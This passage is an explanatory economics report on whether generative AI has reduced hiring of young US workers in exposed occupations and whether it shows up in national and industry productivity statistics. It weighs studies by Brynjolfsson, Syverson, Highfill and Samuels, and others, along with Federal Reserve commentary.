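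Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent.

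The gap came from reduced hiring, with no sign of more departures. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and was largely absent where they use it as an aid. Base pay grew at similar rates in jobs more and less exposed to AI. This fits the Danish results, although base pay excludes bonuses.

The main objection is that prospects in jobs exposed to AI were already worsening before ChatGPT. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupation. The risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's launch in November. The change closely followed interest rates, which the Federal Reserve had begun raising in March. After accounting for those rates, they found almost no additional change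 linked to exposure after the launch. They also found that graduates from 2021 onward were less likely to enter exposed jobs than earlier graduates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that some of the divergence began earlier. But exposed jobs had boomed during the pandemic, and by November 2022 young workers' employment in them, relative to the least exposed jobs, had only fallen back to its 2018–2019 level. This relative employment then fell by roughly another 17 percentage points and kept falling after interest rates peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes their estimate, although their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. Unemployment claims also measure entry-level hiring poorly, because graduates who have never had a job often cannot claim.

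Two checks by Brynjolfsson and colleagues weaken the case further. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed jobs from 18 to 9 percentage points. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap that opened between 2022 and 2024 was only about 2 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. Young workers clearly lost ground in exposed jobs at the firms in the ADP sample, but the national decline may be much smaller, and AI's share of it is unknown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

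The payroll data did not show which firms had adopted AI, whereas the Danish surveys recorded which employers encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment of young workers fell in several exposed occupations, but no more steeply at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Across their sample, the share of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 0.6 percentage points from about 8 percent. They estimate that encouragement could account for at most 0.14 points, or about a quarter of the fall.

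This is evidence that Danish employers who embraced chatbots were not replacing young staff with them by the end of 2024. It does not rule out that employers, whether or not they embraced chatbots, hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to improve. The Danish records also end before the US gap widened from 15 to 19 percent.

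## Do US productivity statistics show an effect of AI?

Pay records don't show any gains from AI that employers keep as profit or pass on to customers as lower prices. National productivity statistics should include both if statisticians measure prices correctly. US labor productivity has grown faster since 2022, but the faster growth began before generative AI was in wide use, and economists disagree about whether AI has added to it since.

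The usual measure is output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, which also excludes government. It grew about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and about 2.2 percent a year from mid-2022, according to *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), by the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group. He sets aside the period between, when productivity jumped and then fell back. Those swings happened mostly because the pandemic changed who was working and how hard firms ran their operations. If the extra 0.7 percentage points a year lasted a decade, GDP per person would be 7 percent higher than it would otherwise be. Productivity grew faster in the boom of 1995 to 2004, at nearly 3 percent a year.

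Productivity growth has not picked up further as AI use has spread. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a 2.1 percent increase over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annualized rate of 3.6 percent for that quarter alone, or about 0.9 percent in three months.

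The Bureau published those figures on November 5. Three weeks later, the government raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The revision will probably raise the productivity figures too. If the estimate of hours worked stays the same, the extra output adds roughly 0.2 points to productivity growth over the year.

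### Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025

Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the payroll study of young workers, made the best-known claim that AI already shows up in these statistics. In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, he estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade. He has long been optimistic about this. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) describes his $400 bet with the economist Robert Gordon about productivity growth in the 2020s, which Brynjolfsson called "more of a reputational bet".

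His estimate relied on two new figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 by about 403,000, and a tracking estimate (a running forecast based on monthly data) put fourth-quarter GDP growth at an annualized 3.7 percent. Strong output with fewer workers than previously counted implies higher productivity.

The jobs revision explains about a fifth of the difference between 1.4 and 2.7 percent, and the rest had to come from output. The revision removed 403,000 jobs from US payrolls of about 159 million, or a quarter of a percent. Producing the same output with that many fewer workers raises productivity by a quarter of a percent.

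The government has since cut its estimate of fourth-quarter growth from 3.7 percent to 0.2 percent, according to the data in Brown's article. This lowers GDP in that quarter by about 0.9 percent. Brynjolfsson's 2.7 percent estimate then falls to about 1.8 percent if he compared the fourth quarter of 2025 with the fourth quarter of 2024. If he compared averages for the two years, it falls only to about 2.5 percent, because the fourth quarter is just one of the four in the 2025 average.

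Both corrections probably lower the estimate too much, because a long federal shutdown held down GDP that autumn and the government's own output doesn't count toward nonfarm business productivity. But even the original estimate would not have made 2025 unusual. Marketplace reported that productivity had also grown 2.7 percent in 2024, based on the figures available at the time.

### Solow's paradox and the J-curve

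Economists had a similar argument about computers. In 1987, Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Reed College's *Information Technology and Productivity*). Economists took about 13 years to agree that information technology had contributed a lot to US growth, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper (Highfill and Samuels, 2026). They came to agree partly because the statistics had improved. For example, the Bureau only began counting software purchases as investment in 1999.

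Highfill and Samuels report that economists credited much of the earlier productivity gain to producing information technology and investing in it, but found little evidence of further gains among the businesses that used it. AI could follow the same pattern, with productivity rising at software and cloud companies well before it rises at the businesses that use their products.

Brynjolfsson explains a delay with the productivity J-curve, which he developed with Syverson and Daniel Rock. To benefit from a major new technology, firms have to train staff and redesign how they work. Standard accounts treat the cost as an ordinary expense, although the training and redesign have lasting value. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms invest and too high once the investment raises output.

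Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. It assigns five of them to redesign its procedures around AI, so measured output falls to 95 units and measured productivity by 5 percent. If the five had built a new office instead, their work would have counted as output. The next year all 100 work in production, and the new procedures raise output to 108 units. Measured productivity rises almost 14 percent from the year before, though it is only 8 percent above its starting level. Part of that 8 percent is a return on the redesign, which the statistics never counted as capital.

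Brynjolfsson read the 2025 figures as showing the US economy moving from the investment phase to the phase when gains appear. The J-curve gives that timing little support. Syverson notes that with earlier technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade, and he considers it too early to say where on the curve AI is. Most firms were still using AI in only a few business functions at the end of 2025, so much of the reorganizing was probably still to come.

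The argument is also hard to test with aggregate data alone, because weak productivity growth fits its first phase and strong growth fits its second. A test would need a separate measure of how much firms spend on training and reorganization.

### What else could explain faster growth?

The main argument against crediting AI is that productivity growth sped up in mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. Syverson points to another possible cause. During the pandemic, Americans changed jobs and started businesses at higher rates, and the timing of that change matches the start of the speed-up. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board (2026) judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity "appear[s] to be small so far" and that the recent pickup probably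 reflects factors older than generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely in the future.

Syverson answers his own objection by suggesting that AI may have begun contributing later, whatever started the speed-up. The worker surveys make this plausible, since their potential output gain of 1.1 percent by late 2024 is about half a percentage point a year, most of the extra 0.7 points. But growth was already at the higher rate before that gain could have begun. For AI to have supplied half a point of it by 2024, the contribution from something else must have fallen by about the same amount. This could have happened if, for instance, the boost from pandemic job changes wore off, but nobody has shown that it did happen.

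Productivity may also have risen because firms used their existing staff and equipment more intensively. A restaurant whose staff serve 10 percent more diners per shift has higher measured productivity, even if nobody has found a better way to run it. This is likely to happen when hiring is low and demand holds up, as in 2025. The San Francisco Fed publishes a version of TFP that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, and it grew more slowly than labor productivity.

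That comparison needs care because labor productivity includes capital deepening and so normally grows faster than TFP. The test is whether TFP itself sped up. Syverson says the pattern in labor productivity also holds for TFP, which counts against the idea that extra equipment explains the whole pattern, but he doesn't adjust for how hard firms worked their staff. Low hiring is also ambiguous evidence. If firms hired fewer beginners because AI could do some of their work, weak hiring would be one way AI raises productivity.

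### The data-center boom

AI investment makes US productivity statistics harder to interpret because it raises output whether or not anyone uses AI well. A new data center counts toward GDP when a company builds it. But GDP rises by less than the amount spent because much of the equipment is imported. If a US company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, imports rise by the same amount, and GDP does not change.

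Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add up the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment to GDP growth, and subtract estimated imports. They find that these categories added meaningfully to growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, although imports offset much of the contribution in some quarters. The categories also include spending unrelated to AI, such as ordinary office computers.

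GDP can rise without productivity rising, because construction crews and engineers also work more hours. Once the equipment is running, it raises output per hour through capital deepening, which TFP should exclude. Soto and colleagues warn that statisticians may attribute gains from capital deepening to TFP, or the reverse. Statisticians may also misjudge output in services, which they often infer from revenue. If they fail to adjust for a price cut, it looks like a fall in production.

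Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip Jefferson similarly said in November 2026 that spending on the AI buildout was adding to demand and inflation, while productivity gains could ease prices only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

### Comparing industries

If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have increased most in the industries that use AI most. Comparing industries is a better test than looking at the national total because a change that affects all industries equally, such as a recession, doesn't alter the differences between them.

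Highfill and Samuels ran the most formal test. They ranked sectors by the share of companies using AI in 2022 and classed the top quarter as AI-intensive. These were information, professional services, real estate, education and the management of companies. They used difference-in-differences to compare productivity growth in 1998–2021 with growth in 2022 and 2023 across 61 industries within the ranked sectors. TFP growth in AI-intensive industries rose by 2.1 percentage points a year relative to the others, which was clearly significant. Labor productivity growth rose by a relative 1.3 points, which was only marginally significant.

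The averages behind these estimates make them less impressive.

| Average annual growth | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.75% | 2.01% | +1.26 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.47% | −0.41% | −0.88 |
| Labor productivity, AI-intensive industries | 2.91% | 2.99% | +0.08 |
| Labor productivity, other industries | 1.24% | 0.02% | −1.22 |

Labor productivity in the AI-intensive industries grew at almost the same rate as before. Nearly all of the 1.3-point estimate comes from a slump in the other industries. The estimate assumes that the AI-intensive industries would have had the same slump without AI. But the pandemic recovery ended and interest rates rose sharply in those years, which may have hurt construction or transport more than software.

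The result also depends on how Highfill and Samuels define an AI-intensive industry. When they used AI adoption in 2018 instead, finance entered the top group and education dropped out. The TFP estimate fell to 0.9 points with a standard error of 1.0, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to 3 points. Neither productivity estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. They call their findings preliminary and present both versions.

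Neither version provides much evidence about chatbots, because only one of the two later years follows ChatGPT's release and the 2022 adoption figures mostly reflect older kinds of AI. A sector could also enter the top group with as few as 7 percent of its companies using AI.

Syverson used newer data to measure how much each sector added to national productivity growth in 2019–2025. He subtracted what it had added in 2007–2019 and compared the change with the sector's AI adoption in 2025. Contributions tended to rise more in sectors that used more AI, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, with low adoption and a large increase. Excluding it more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson warns against dropping an inconvenient sector from so small a sample. The 2019–2025 period also starts three years before ChatGPT's release and includes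 the whole pandemic.

Bick, Blandin and Deming used reported time savings in place of adoption rates in their 2025 update for the St. Louis Fed. Productivity had grown faster relative to its pre-pandemic trend in industries whose workers reported larger savings. Time savings are a more relevant measure than adoption because they reflect how much workers benefit, not only whether their employer uses AI. But the result is a correlation across a small number of industries, and those with the largest savings, such as information, differ from the rest in many other ways.

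Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by exposure to AI. Productivity had grown faster in the most exposed group, but the trends in all three had been fairly steady, with no recent break. They would take a widening gap between the groups as an early sign of an effect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship across the whole economy, but gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses.

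Output per worker in the information sector rose 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, usually grows fast, but this rise was well above its average of 7.7 percent since 2010.

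The information sector has only 1.8 percent of US employment but produces between 5 and 6 percent of GDP, so six extra points of growth there would add about a third of a point to national productivity growth. The sector includes many of the companies that sell AI services or run data centers, so the jump may reflect the production of AI more than its use, as happened with computers in the 1990s. It could also be a fluke, since it appears in a single year of data from one sector.

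### Why a small effect is hard to detect

In *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, a speech in May 2026, New York Fed President John Williams said that changes in the trend of US productivity growth are obvious only in hindsight, which he called "the recognition problem". Productivity has grown by just over 2 percent a year over the long run, but growth in any single year has ranged from −2 to 7 percent, and the government often revises the figures by a meaningful amount. When productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of the trend only gradually for most of the decade, then cut it sharply in 1979. Professional forecasters also took several years to recognize the acceleration of the mid-1990s and the slowdown a decade later.

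Williams doesn't think the forecasters were careless. A standard statistical filter, which adjusts its estimate of the trend a little with each new figure, would have been about as slow. A faster filter would register many temporary swings as lasting changes.

Those past shifts were also larger than anything the surveys imply for AI. Productivity growth roughly doubled in the 1990s, from about 1.5 to 3 percent a year, while reported time savings from AI imply a gain of at most half a percentage point a year. AI's effect would be even harder to detect if it builds up slowly, as Jefferson expects. In his speech *New technology, old questions* on November 13, 2026, he said AI could raise the economy's productive capacity "substantially but gradually" and that the size and timing of the gains were uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*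 (2026).

A rough calculation gives a sense of the wait. Assume that annual growth varies randomly around its trend with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that economists want the average to differ from the old trend by two standard errors before they accept that the trend has changed. The number of years they need is then:

years ≈ (2 × standard deviation ÷ change in trend)²

A change in productivity growth of 1.5 percentage points takes about two years to detect, one of 0.5 points takes 16 years, and one of 0.3 points takes 44. Actual fluctuations partly reverse themselves, which shortens these times, but data revisions and pandemic distortions lengthen them. By the same formula, the whole increase in growth since mid-2022, from 1.5 to 2.2 percent, would take about eight years to confirm, and economists would still have to work out how much of it came from AI.
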